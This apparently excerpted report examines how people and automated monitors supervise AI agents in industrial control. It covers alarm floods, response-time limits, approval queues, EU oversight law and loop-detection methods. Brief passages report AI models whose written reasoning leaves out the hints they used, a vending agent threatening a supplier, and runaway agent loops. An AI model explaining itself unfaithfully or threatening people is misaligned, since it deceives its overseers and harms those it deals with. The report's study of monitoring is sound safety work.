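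The investigation by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the British safety regulator, found that the two operators had received 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes. That is 25 a minute, or 25 times the rate that counts as a flood. Just silencing them would have taken much of the operators' time. A blocked outlet can trigger level, pressure and flow alarms in every connected vessel, and the order in which they arrive does not show which problem came first.

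HSE's short case summary, *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, also mentions that the screens gave no overview of the process and that staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. The flood of alarms was therefore one cause among several. With fewer alarms, the valve indicator would still have been wrong, but the operators might have had time to notice that liquid was entering the vessel and none was leaving.

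A compensating agent could make alarm floods more abrupt. While the agent can still increase cooling, the control room stays quiet. Once the cooling valve is fully open, the rising oil temperature triggers an alarm, and equipment downstream starts to raise alarms too. If the agent is still adjusting other valves at that point, it also changes the readings the operator is trying to interpret.

AI may help by ranking alarms, as some of the commercial agents already do. But the ranking depends on the software's estimate of the plant's state, so a program that relied on the valve indicator at Milford Haven might have ranked the crucial level alarm far down. CISA and ASD's ACSC say AI can also raise false alarms, which distract operators and can lead to further mistakes.

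### What learned systems add

Unlike a PID controller, a trained model has no short formula that staff can consult to explain a valve move. CISA and ASD's ACSC say that LLMs and deep-learning systems are often opaque, which makes errors harder to diagnose and recovery slower. Developers also usually build some randomness into LLMs, so the same readings can lead to different actions on different days. Operators normally learn how a controller behaves by watching it, and randomness makes this harder.

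The agent's behavior can also change suddenly. Suppose the staff at the exchanger have learned that the agent never moves the valve by more than 5 percentage points at a time. The vendor then installs a new version that sometimes moves it by 15. On the first night after the update, the night shift can't tell whether a 15-point move is a fault or normal for the new version. An agent can also become less accurate without an update if the plant changes and the training data no longer match it.

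Language-model agents can explain their decisions in plain English, but the explanation is also generated text and may not describe what actually produced the decision. Researchers at Anthropic tested this in 2025 by slipping hints about the answer into test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time on average. For DeepSeek R1 the figure was 39%. Both models are now old, and answering test questions is very different from operating valves, so the percentages may not hold for current industrial agents. A plausible but wrong explanation can send staff to the wrong place. If the agent writes that it opened the valve because the river was warm, the operator will probably check the river, even if the fault is in the tubes.

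Explanations can also be too long to check. *AI and the ironies of automation*, by Friedrichsen, applies Bainbridge's paper to agents that write software, which often present a plan for a person to approve. Many plans run to more than 50 or 100 lines, all in the same confident tone. Most are fine, but an occasional error somewhere after line 100 is easy to miss. Friedrichsen calls this probably the worst possible interface for someone who has to catch rare mistakes. This is one developer's opinion, but it agrees with the research on vigilance. An operator reading a recovery plan during an upset would also have less time than a programmer.

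The evidence needed to explain an unexpected valve movement may be split between the plant and the vendor. The plant's archive might show that the valve moved to 80% at 2:10 a.m., but the model's version, its complete input and any written reasoning may be on the vendor's servers, and the people who could interpret them may be off duty in another country. If the log records the agent's commands under the same name as an operator's or an ordinary controller's, staff on site may not even know that the agent moved the valve.

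CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend logging the inputs and outputs of AI components and giving the AI its own identity in the log. They also advise plant owners to require vendors to notify them of any discovery that a product can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. These measures would make an investigation much easier but would help less during the event, since someone still has to read and understand the log.

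### Whether displays and explanations restore understanding

In a talk hosted by NASA, the speakers argue that designers should show people what the automation is doing. When automation fails, people respond poorly because they have lost awareness of the situation. More automation increases both the benefits when it works and the problems when it fails. Transparency can reduce those problems, and the speakers suggest that it may be a "free lunch", meaning that it has no drawbacks.

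Woods and Sarter also want better feedback, which they distinguish from just making data available. They think a good display helps people notice things they were not looking for. It should show changes as well as the current state, indicate what will happen next, and let someone spot an abnormal pattern at a glance. On day 50 at the exchanger, a screen that read "valve 80%" would contain the warning, but staff would be much less likely to overlook a graph of the valve's position since day 0, with a line projecting when it will be fully open.

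Experiments in simulated control rooms have begun to test AI support. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, used a simulated formaldehyde plant with 92 participants, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, whom they divided into four groups of 23:

| Group | Filtering of less important alarms | Procedures on screen | Advice from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No |
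| 2 | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each participant dealt with three faults. In the hardest, which came with an alarm flood, the cooling-water system failed and only a worker out in the plant could repair it. The participant had to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes.

In an earlier paper, *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, members of the same team (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) found that AI advice of this kind can improve operators' performance and reduce their mental workload, but that operators may become less aware of the situation as they come to depend on the advice. Managers who measure only performance would not notice this decline. All three faults in the 2025 experiment were in the plant rather than the AI, so the experiment can't show what operators do when the advice is wrong, which is the case that matters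 most for a feedback-loop failure.

Medical researchers have studied wrong advice more directly. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* was a pilot study in which most participants were nurses. Participants rated incorrect recommendations as less trustworthy than correct ones, but still accepted half of the incorrect ones. They also rejected about one in six of the correct ones. People evidently do not always overrule a recommendation they doubt.

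Explanations have not reliably solved this. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), a study of people reading X-ray images, incorrect AI feedback reduced accuracy by 9.6% among students and 4.3% among qualified radiographers. Heat maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced the AI, tended to make people less sure of their diagnosis. The feedback still helped overall, although the AI was poor. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found problems such as over-reliance in ten of them. In two, adding explanations or building the AI into the normal workflow did not change how much people relied on it. Woods's 2025 presentation includes another study in which explanations did not improve how well people and AI performed together.

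*Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control* tested advice with and without heat maps on instructors and student controllers, and measured their mental workload, their acceptance of the system and whether they intended to use it. Those outcomes matter to a company that wants staff to adopt a tool, but an explanation that makes people more willing to accept advice could do harm when the advice is wrong.

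None of these medical studies involved a process that changes while someone is thinking, so they are only a rough guide to control rooms. CISA and ASD's ACSC call it an open question whether current explanation tools are adequate for plants. On this evidence, a plant has better reason to invest in showing what the agent is doing, and how much further it can adjust the process, than in having it explain its reasons. If the screen shows a valve as 80% open, an operator can send someone to check, but there is no such physical check on the agent's reasons.

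## When does human supervision prevent these failures?

Even when staff can see what is going wrong, they have to stop it before it does harm. The *process safety time* is the time between a fault and the harm it causes if nobody and nothing intervenes. Howard (2026), in *Chlorine Does Not Wait for Outlook*, sets out what has to fit into it:

detection + communication + response + protective action < process safety time

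Detection lasts until a sensor or a person picks up the fault. Communication lasts until a warning reaches someone who can act on it. Response covers noticing the warning, understanding it and deciding what to do. The protective action is complete only once it has worked, for example when a valve has closed and the pressure has stopped rising.

### A slow fault and a fast one

Suppose an agent in a frozen-food warehouse acts on a faulty sensor and turns the cooling down. The food starts at −22 °C, warms by 0.5 °C an hour and spoils above −18 °C, so the process safety time is eight hours. A separate thermometer triggers an alarm at −21 °C, two hours after the fault.

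Other faults leave far less time. *Determining the Effectiveness of the Human Safeguard*, a paper from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, describes a vessel with a pressure alarm. If something blocks the vessel's outlet, an operator who hears the alarm has enough time to respond. But if someone has left a bypass open on the fuel gas line, the pressure passes the vessel's limit in under 60 seconds.

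The table applies the time condition to the warehouse and to the open bypass. All the figures except the 60 seconds are invented. The last column assumes an interlock that shuts off the gas without human action.

| Step | Warehouse, with a person responding | Vessel, with a person responding | Vessel, with an interlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 2 hours | 10 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Communication | 5 minutes | 1 second | Under 1 second |
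| Response | 25 minutes | 3 minutes | Under 1 second |
| Protective action | 1 hour | 5 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Total | 3.5 hours | 3 minutes 16 seconds | About 16 seconds |
| Process safety time | 8 hours | 60 seconds | 60 seconds |

A person can save the food with hours to spare but can't act in time to protect the vessel. Training wouldn't make the vessel safer, because even an operator who decided in 50 seconds would be too late. The same alarm gives enough warning of a blocked outlet, so engineers have to check the warning time for each fault, not just for each alarm.

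Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, estimate the time left after an alarm by dividing the gap between the alarm setting and the danger point by how fast the reading is changing. In one of their examples, a gas compressor has an alarm at 80 °C and a limit of 120 °C, so an operator would have at least 20 minutes only if the temperature rose by no more than 2 °C a minute. They cite industry guidance that recommends allowing a person at least 20 to 30 minutes to respond to a safety alarm. They simulated three faults in the design of a chemical plant, including one at this compressor. All three left much less time than that, and they concluded that alarms would not be effective protection against any of them.

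In a reinforcing loop, dividing the remaining margin by the current rate of change can badly overestimate the time left. Suppose a temperature deviation doubles every seven minutes, the alarm sounds at 5 °C above the setpoint, and the equipment fails at 40 °C above it. When the alarm sounds, the temperature is rising by about 0.5 °C a minute, so dividing the remaining 35 °C by that rate gives the operator 70 minutes. But the deviation will reach 40 °C after three more doublings, which take only 21 minutes. Lowering the alarm threshold to 2.5 °C would add just seven minutes. Akintoye and Harrow check their estimates with a simulation of the plant, which can account for a changing rate. For an agent, the simulation would also have to include the agent's own actions, because those actions drive the loop.

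Besides enough time, operators need clear alarms and practical actions that don't put them in danger, according to *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Critical Process Deviations* (2017). The paper also describes how plants can collect data on how often the human response fails when it is needed. A plant that relies on its operators to stop an agent could use drills to measure this failure rate instead of assuming that they will respond.

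### Warnings that never arrive

On 13 November 2026, automatic dosing equipment put too much chlorine into a hotel swimming pool in Brühl, Germany. The chlorine affected fifteen guests, four of whom went to hospital. The theme park that runs the hotel told reporters that its monitoring system had sent warning emails, but a Microsoft outage had kept them from arriving.

The monitoring system detected the problem, but the warning did not reach anyone in time. The dosing fault and the email outage were separate failures, and Microsoft had no control over the pump. Howard argues that a safety analysis should include any communications service that a protective action depends on. It is unclear from the news reports whether the pool also had a local siren or an automatic cut-off for the pump. Neither would have depended on email, and the cut-off would not have required anyone to act.

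Detection can also fail. Akintoye and Harrow write that a faulty level sensor at the Buncefield oil depot in England prevented an alarm from reaching the operator as a tank filled. A separate safety switch also failed to stop the flow, and the tank overflowed and exploded.

An agent that requests approval by email or chat has the same weakness as the hotel's warnings, so its designers must decide what it does if no answer comes. If it goes ahead, it is unsupervised for as long as the messages fail. If it waits, the process must be able to wait safely.

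### One person and many agents

A company can save money by having one person supervise many agents, but then their requests form a queue. Suppose 20 agents each ask for approval once an hour on average, and the supervisor needs two minutes per request. That is 40 minutes of work an hour, which seems to leave plenty of slack. Even so, a request waits four minutes on average before the supervisor starts on it. The formula is

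mean wait = s × u / (1 − u)

where s is the average time per request and u is the share of the supervisor's time that requests take up. Here u is two thirds, so the mean wait is 2 × 2 = 4 minutes.

| Requests per agent per hour | Share of the supervisor's time | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 1 minute |
| 1 | 67% | 4 minutes |
| 1.25 | 83% | 10 minutes |
| 1.4 | 93% | 28 minutes |
| 1.5 | 100% | Grows without limit |

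Going from 1 request per hour to 1.4 adds 40% to the work but multiplies the mean wait by seven. At 1.5, the supervisor has no spare time to catch up after a busy spell, so the queue never clears for good. Some requests also wait much longer than the mean. Even at one request per hour, about one in eight waits more than ten minutes. These waits count as communication time in the time condition, so a supervisor who is fast enough for 20 agents on a quiet day may be too slow on a busy one.

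The formula assumes one supervisor, requests that arrive at random and independently, and review times that vary widely, with many short reviews and a few long ones. It also assumes agents keep making new requests while they wait. If every review took exactly two minutes, the mean waits would be half as long. If each agent stopped until it had an answer, the queue could never exceed 20 requests, but in a bad hour most of the agents might be idle.

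Adding a second supervisor would cut the 28-minute wait to about half a minute. If the existing supervisor worked alone but spent one minute on each request instead of two, the wait would fall to just under a minute, at no cost to the company. A supervisor with a long queue therefore has a strong reason to skim requests.

The assumption that requests are independent is the most likely to fail, because a power cut or a strange batch of raw material can leave every agent needing help at once. If all 20 agents request it at the same moment and each review takes exactly two minutes, the last agent waits 38 minutes with one supervisor and still waits 18 minutes with two.

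### Robotaxis in the San Francisco power cut

Power failed in San Francisco at about 1:09 p.m. on 20 December 2025, according to ThaiCERT's *Waymo Temporarily Suspends Service After Power Outage in San Francisco* (2025), and traffic lights went dark. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reports that the outages affected up to 130,000 customers, and that videos showed cars from the driverless taxi company Waymo stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

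Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains the stall. The company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation before crossing. That Saturday they crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions, and a spike in requests created a backlog. Some answers came late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was new, and they had worked in smaller outages. The number of requests grows with the number of cars on the road and the number of traffic lights that are out, so a check that suits a small fleet in a small outage can overwhelm the staff when both are larger.

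Stanford CIS, a research centre on technology and law, points out that some of the stalled robotaxis were also blocking others, so clearing a jam could mean moving particular cars first. That may be difficult if remote assistance treats each car as independent. A reinforcing loop could also form, in which a car waiting for an answer blocks the street and the cars behind it then need help too. Waymo doesn't report whether this happened.

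A spokesperson announced shortly after 7 p.m., about six hours after the power failed, that Waymo had suspended its service (Mission Local, 2025). The company told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves. Service resumed on Sunday afternoon. A street full of stopped cars can hold up a fire engine, even though stopping may look like a safe state for a single car.

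Waymo has since started giving its cars information about regional outages so that they cross dark junctions more decisively. This should reduce requests for confirmation, which helps more in a sudden spike than hiring a few extra staff. It also means fewer human checks in unusual conditions, so it is an improvement only if the cars handle dark junctions well on their own. The 7,000 crossings are some evidence that they do, although Waymo does not say how many needed confirmation. It also gives no figures for staff or waiting times, so outsiders cannot tell how overloaded the system was. Waymo attributes the city's gridlock mainly to the scale of the outage and the number of dead traffic lights.

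### When approval becomes routine

A supervisor can keep up with the queue and still not check the requests properly. *Approval fatigue* is the tendency to approve requests with less and less thought as they pile up. It is related to the complacency of people who watch reliable automation, but approval fatigue affects people who must respond to every request, so the system records a decision even when the supervisor hasn't considered the request.

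Much of the evidence comes from medicine, where prescribing software interrupts doctors with safety alerts. In a 2006 review, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Many of those overrides were justified because the alerts often did not matter for the patient. Jessica Ancker and colleagues reported in 2017 that clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one they received during a patient's visit. Dismissing an alert, like approving an agent's request, lets a busy person get back to work, though the two actions are not quite the same.

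*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) studied users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. New users let the agent act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may have been moving from approving each step to watching and stepping in, rather than becoming careless. This habit is more reasonable for programmers, who can usually undo a bad change to their code, than for someone supervising a reactor.

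Suppose the supervisor with 20 agents receives one request per agent per hour, or 160 in an eight-hour shift. If one request in a thousand is dangerous, the supervisor sees a dangerous one about every six shifts. If they accept half of these, as participants in the clinical pilot study did with incorrect recommendations, one gets through about every 12 shifts. In this rough example, the supervisor usefully halves the number of dangerous actions, but a company that assumed human approval would catch them all would seriously underestimate the remaining risk.

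Adding a person does not always improve decisions. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone, by a fairly small 0.23 standard deviations. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI at the task, but to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

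This suggests that approval is most useful when the supervisor has information the agent lacks, for example that a crew is working on the pipe the agent is about to open. It is least useful when the supervisor has the same readings and less time to study them. But these experiments measured average performance. A plant may care more about rare disasters, and a supervisor who prevents one explosion is well worth having even if they make a hundred other decisions slightly worse.

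### How much to leave to people

In voluntary guidance from December 2025, CISA, ASD's ACSC and their partner agencies advise plant owners to limit AI's active control of equipment without a "human in the loop", meaning a person who takes part in the decisions. They also say that AI such as LLMs "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in plants, partly because it can produce plausible but false information.

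The agencies warn that when AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators notice them. They suggest using safety thresholds or readings from other sensors to determine when a person must step in, and providing a way to return to conventional automation or manual control. This is more realistic than expecting someone to watch a screen all day. For a fault that develops in seconds, though, a threshold that alerts a person is no better than the vessel's pressure alarm.

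Supporters of more autonomy point out that people make mistakes, get tired and react slowly. Evidence from plants without AI supports this. White, in *Can Your Operators Respond Quickly Enough to Safety Alarms?*, says that in a disproportionate share of process safety incidents, the required actions did not happen as planned or happened too late. White responds by defining what operators must do and how quickly, which supports improving supervision as much as reducing it. Incident records also undercount operators' successes, because an operator who notices a problem and fixes it usually prevents the incident that would have been recorded.

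A better argument for autonomy is that waiting for human approval can cause harm, because the agent then acts on older readings. The agent could take new readings before acting, but the supervisor would have approved the action based on the old ones, which may no longer be accurate.

A third view is that people should set goals and handle exceptions, while fixed devices provide fast protection. Process plants have long worked roughly like this. Akintoye and Harrow describe an ordinary control system as the first layer of protection and alarms with human operators as the second. The third layer is a separate safety system, with its own sensors and valves, that automatically brings the process to a safe state. An agent would belong in the first layer, so the other two would remain if it failed.

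This division fits the time condition better than the other two positions because it gives each job to whoever can finish it in time. But people who handle only exceptions get little practice, and exceptions can come all at once, as they did in San Francisco. A plant that divides work this way needs enough staff for its worst hour, or a process that can wait safely until someone is free.

### What European law requires

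The EU's AI Act will make some human oversight compulsory for "high-risk" systems, including some that serve as safety components in critical infrastructure. The main requirements for these systems did not yet apply in early December 2026. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an EU law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

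| Requirement | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation, including supervision of autonomous mobile machines | 20 January 2027 |
| AI Act's oversight rules for listed high-risk uses, including critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act's oversight rules for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Equivalent AI rules for machinery, which the Commission must add to the Machinery Regulation | By 2 August 2028 |

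The last row reflects another change, which will bring AI in machinery under the Machinery Regulation instead of directly under the AI Act's high-risk requirements. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that lawmakers wanted to spare manufacturers two overlapping sets of rules. The Commission has yet to write the rules that will determine how strict the result is.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, overrule its output, and bring it to a halt in a safe state with a "stop" button or something similar. The safe state matters in a plant because cutting the power to an agent could leave a valve in whatever position it was in.

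Many industrial agents may fall outside these rules. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), software that only assists users or optimises performance does not automatically count as a safety component if its failure creates no health or safety risk. Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are mostly exempt too, unless their design changes significantly.

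The Machinery Regulation is more specific about autonomous mobile machines, such as driverless vehicles in a warehouse. Its consolidated text (European Union, 2026) requires such a machine, where relevant, to have a "supervisory function" that lets a person monitor it remotely and warns them of present or imminent danger. The supervisor may only stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and state. They may do so only when they can see the machine and its working area, directly or indirectly, and its protective devices are working. The machine must not be able to operate when the supervisory function is inactive.

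The control system must also perform the safety functions by itself, even when a supervisor gives the orders. This is close to the third view, since a vehicle about to hit someone has to brake without waiting for the supervisor. If every vehicle in a fleet stopped when it lost its link to the supervisor, people nearby would be safer, but one network fault could stop a whole warehouse.

Neither Article 14 nor the supervisory function limits how many machines one person may supervise or how long a request may wait. A company could give each vehicle a working stop button and a complete display and still assign so many vehicles to one person that nobody would press the button in time.

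Under Article 14, overseers should also remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. In *Automation bias in the AI Act*, Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier argue that the Act's focus on the companies that provide AI systems does not deal adequately with design and context as causes of this bias. The queue is one such cause. A supervisor may know all about automation bias, but with 28 requests an hour and two minutes for each, they have only four minutes an hour left for anything that needs a closer look.

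## What monitoring can catch a loop before it does damage?

A supervisor with a few spare minutes an hour cannot check every loop, so a plant needs monitors to pick out the ones that need attention. A *monitor* is a device, program or person that detects trouble but does not itself block actions. Engineers can use one to track the process, the controller's effort, the agent's behaviour or the measurements.

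### Watching the process

Most plants already have a simple monitor, an alarm at a fixed limit. If the oil alarm on the heat exchanger is set at 65 °C, it stays silent through ten readings of 62 °C in a row, although ten such readings together are strong evidence that something has changed. The *cumulative-sum test*, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, adds up small deviations like these:

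S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − μ − k)

Here x(t) is the latest reading, μ is the normal average, and k is an allowance that the monitor subtracts each time. The sum starts at zero and cannot go below it. The monitor raises an alarm when the sum passes a threshold, h. While the process is normal, the allowance keeps pulling the sum back towards zero. The university lecture slides *Statistical Process Control* (Bourazas, 2026) give the best k as half the shift the engineer wants to catch.

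Suppose the oil readings normally vary around 60 °C with a standard deviation of 1 °C, and the engineer wants to catch a rise of 1 °C. That makes k 0.5, and the engineer sets h at 5. Wax begins to settle on the tubes after the fourth minute.

| Minute | Reading | Reading − 60 − 0.5 | Sum S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.3 °C | −0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 59.1 °C | −1.4 | 0 |
| 3 | 61.0 °C | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 59.8 °C | −0.7 | 0 |
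| 5 | 61.6 °C | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 6 | 60.9 °C | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| 7 | 61.9 °C | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| 8 | 60.6 °C | 0.1 | 3.0 |
| 9 | 61.4 °C | 0.9 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 61.8 °C | 1.3 | 5.2 |

The alarm comes at minute 10, although no reading has reached 62 °C. This version detects only rises, so detecting falls requires a second sum with the signs reversed.

The test is less suited to small, quick swings, because the low readings cancel the high ones. For those, the control engineer Tore Hägglund proposed in 1995 that the monitor add up the deviation between one crossing of the setpoint and the next, and count how many of these sums are too large to be noise. Comparing successive sums also shows whether the swings are growing. In the earlier example with a gain of 0.8 and readings two minutes old, the sums for successive half-swings are 46, 67 and 97, so each is about 1.45 times the last. With readings one minute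 old, they are 16 and then 12, so the swings are dying away. But the comparison needs two complete half-swings, and by then the oil in the first case has swung far in both directions.

An oscillation alarm detects swings in a loop but doesn't identify their cause. *Reinforcement Learning for Control of Valves* (2020) cites an estimate that valves cause 30% of oscillation problems in process loops. A sticking valve doesn't respond to small changes in its command until they add up, then jumps to a new position, and the controller has to reverse. *Optimal Transport Image Representation and Deep Covariance Alignment (CORAL)* (2026) notes that sticking would be easy to detect from the valve's true position, but plants rarely measure that, so most methods infer sticking from the process reading and the controller's output. An engineer can narrow down the cause by holding the command still for a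 few minutes. If the swings continue, they come from somewhere else in the plant. If they stop, the cause is either the agent or a sticking valve, which retraining the agent won't free.

### Watching the controller's effort

A monitor on the oil temperature would have missed the dirt slowly building up in the exchanger, because the agent kept the temperature steady by opening the valve further. The same cumulative-sum test works if x is the valve's average opening each day. Suppose that figure normally varies around 40% with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and the engineer scales k to 1 and h to 10 to match. Without random variation, the sum passes 10 on day 9, more than seven weeks before the valve reaches its limit.

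A cruder rule that raises an alert whenever the valve is more than 90% open would do so on day 56, only four days before the agent runs out of cooling, but it needs no tuning and rarely gives false alarms. The more sensitive test is more prone to them, because valves also open further on hot days and when the plant is busy. To avoid these false alarms, the monitor has to compare the valve opening with what the current load and water temperature would normally require.

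In a reinforcing loop, by contrast, the corrections add up and the result fails to improve. In the waxy exchanger, a monitor could count consecutive valve moves in the same direction and raise an alert if the reading is no better after the fifth. On the Lion Air flight, MCAS repeated its nose-down command more than 20 times. A counter could have revealed the repetition within the first few commands, without information about which sensor was wrong.

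Monitoring valve commands costs little because plants usually store them anyway. It has to be automatic because one control engineer in a refinery or chemical plant looks after 400 to 500 loops, according to *The Value and Use of Data in Chemical Engineering Practice* (2022).

### Watching the agent

For agents that call software tools, the usual checks are simple rules. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists a limit on the number of steps, an alert if nothing has changed for a set number of steps, and a check for repeated actions. The check for repeated actions converts each tool call and its arguments into a short code, or fingerprint, and looks for the same code among recent calls. *The cognitive companion* (2026) reports that LangGraph, a widely used framework for building agents, stops a run after 25 steps by default, and that another framework, OpenHands, checks for five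 patterns of behavior that suggest an agent is stuck.

Repetition is common enough to be worth checking for. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) counted how often an agent made the same call with identical arguments at least three turns in a row. One model did this in 12.4% of its samples and another in 28.9%. The evaluation also flagged stalled reasoning, defined as more than 75% overlap in wording from one step to the next, and found one agent stuck repeating that it was giving up.

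These rules need changes before they suit a plant, where an agent that reads the same flow meter every minute should make identical calls all day. A runaway agent may never repeat itself exactly, for example if it opens a valve to 45%, then 50%, then 55%. The vending agent that threatened its supplier every day changed the deadline each time. A coarser fingerprint, such as "opened valve 7 further", would catch the valve moves. *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (2026) addresses harmless repeats in an agent that operates phone apps. Its detector records each action together with the state of the screen, and triggers on repeated pairs, on actions that change nothing and on short cycles between a few screens. In a plant, equipment readings could replace the screen state.

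For an agent that runs all year, a limit on the rate of steps makes more sense than a limit on the total. The accounting agent that made 15,000 paid calls spent about $3.33 on each. An alert at $500 would have gone off after about 150 calls, or roughly 36 seconds, if the monitor had counted the calls as they happened.

Engineers can also look for such loops before an agent runs. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) presents a program that searches an agent's code for feedback paths that have no effective limit and lead to costly calls or a growing record. The program could catch a missing retry limit, but not a loop that runs through the plant's pipes, because the pipes do not appear in the code.

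#### Learned monitors

Fixed rules catch only the patterns that somebody anticipated. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, tried a monitor that learns what normal runs look like. At each step, a small model uses features such as the wording, the tool called and the response time to predict what the agent's next step will look like. The monitor feeds the prediction errors into a cumulative sum like the one above. It trains only on healthy runs, which suits plants because few have enough recorded failures to learn from.

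Dubey tested it on language-model agents with planted faults. Depending on the set of runs, it caught between 48% and 100% of loops, and between 17% and 100% of cases in which one tool error led to others. In one comparison, it caught 54% of failures and raised false alarms on 11 of 63 healthy runs, while two fixed checks caught 96% with no false alarms. The checks recomputed the agent's total from the data it had received and confirmed that it had made every required call. Dubey wrote them after looking at failures in the same runs, which inflates their result, but on 120 later runs they still caught 93% of failures and raised no false alarms on the 64 healthy runs.

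The learned monitor also had to be calibrated separately for each agent. Dubey calibrated it on one model, applied it to another doing the same tasks, and got false alarms on 75% of healthy runs. After recalibration it worked well again. A plant that accepts a new version of an agent from its vendor may therefore need to collect healthy runs again, just when surprises are most likely. The monitor also missed slow drift away from the goal and any wrong number that looked plausible.

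A second language model can also review each step. In Dubey's test of this approach, Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 55% of failures, with false alarms 5% of the time. It detected every case in which an agent strayed from its goal, but only 18% of those in which the agent had received corrupted data. A current model would probably do better.

#### Inputs unlike the training data

Agents become brittle when conditions go beyond those in their training data, so it helps to detect when that happens. Checking each reading against its range in the training data is easy but misses unusual combinations. In the waxy exchanger, a high water flow and a low rate of heat removal might each be within range, but the training data never contained both together because more water had always removed more heat.

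The *Mahalanobis distance* measures how unusual a combination is. For two readings that lie a and b standard deviations from their averages and have a correlation of r, the distance is

D = √((a² − 2rab + b²) / (1 − r²))

Suppose the correlation between water flow and heat removal is 0.9. If both are 1.5 standard deviations above average, D is about 1.5, which is ordinary. If flow is 1.5 standard deviations above average and heat removal is 1.5 below, D is about 6.7, which would almost never happen by chance if the data are normally distributed.

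A large distance means that conditions are unfamiliar but not necessarily dangerous, since a good agent may cope with them. The distance can also be small during a fault. For example, a thermometer stuck at 63 °C gives a value the agent has seen thousands of times.

#### Where to concentrate the monitoring

*Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* sets out a general approach to monitoring agents. It comes from Partnership on AI, a group of companies, universities and civil society organisations, and its authors include OpenAI and Microsoft staff. The report defines real-time failure detection as automated monitoring that follows an agent's behaviour as it happens, flags anomalies, and either halts the agent or refers the matter to a person. How much monitoring an agent needs depends on the stakes of its actions, whether they are reversible, and its *affordances*, or what its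 design enables it to do, such as choosing its own tools or remembering earlier sessions. Because no single check catches everything, the report recommends checks before an action, during it and across a series of steps.

Checks that span several steps matter most for feedback loops, because each action in a loop can look reasonable by itself. The proposals mostly concern digital work such as payments and deleted records, so a plant would have to judge reversibility differently. An operator can close an open valve in seconds, but that doesn't restore what has already drained from the tank.

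In *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) say that mature tools for monitoring large numbers of agents do not exist and that logging every step is too expensive. They recommend heavier monitoring for riskier agents, with a check that uses little computation on everything and a more intensive one only on what the first flags. When Anthropic did this for its filters on model outputs, the extra computation fell from 23% to about 1%. However, the second check never runs on a failure that the first one misses.

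Srikumar and Nguyen also address the objection that companies should restrict what agents can do instead of monitoring them. They reply that restrictions depend on someone being able to predict the failures. That is a fair argument for using both restrictions and monitoring, but many dangerous outcomes in a plant, such as an overfull tank, are easy to predict even if the events leading to them are not.

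### Watching the measurements

All of these monitors can fail together if they rely on the same wrong reading. The remedy is a measurement that the agent cannot influence, from either a separate sensor or a physical balance. A balance works because the energy and matter that enter a piece of equipment must either come out or stay inside.

In the exchanger with its outlet thermometer stuck at 63 °C, every reading is within its normal range, but the readings cannot all be correct. Oil enters at 100 °C at 2 kilograms a second, and each kilogram gives up 2 kilojoules for every degree it cools. If the oil left at 63 °C, it would be losing 2 × 2 × 37 = 148 kilowatts. But the agent has opened the water valve, so 8 kilograms of water pass through every second and warm up by 6 °C. At 4.2 kilojoules per kilogram per degree, the water is carrying away about 202 kilowatts. The oil must be losing about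 that much too, so it is leaving at about 50 °C.

A balance shows that something is wrong but not which instrument is faulty, since a bad water meter could produce the same gap. Small errors in every instrument also leave a gap on ordinary days, so a balance will not reveal a very small leak unless the monitor adds up the gap over time. The cumulative-sum test is again useful for this.

The same idea applies outside heat exchangers. At Milford Haven, comparing the liquid entering and leaving the vessel would have contradicted the valve indicator. If the drinks factory's system did miss the holiday cans, the falling stock of empty cans would have exposed the error.

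Software can remove this independence without anyone noticing. If a program replaces a suspect thermometer reading with a value calculated from the water side, the balance will always add up, because one half is calculated from the other. The designer of such a substitution has to make sure the monitor still receives the original reading.

### Why most alarms are false

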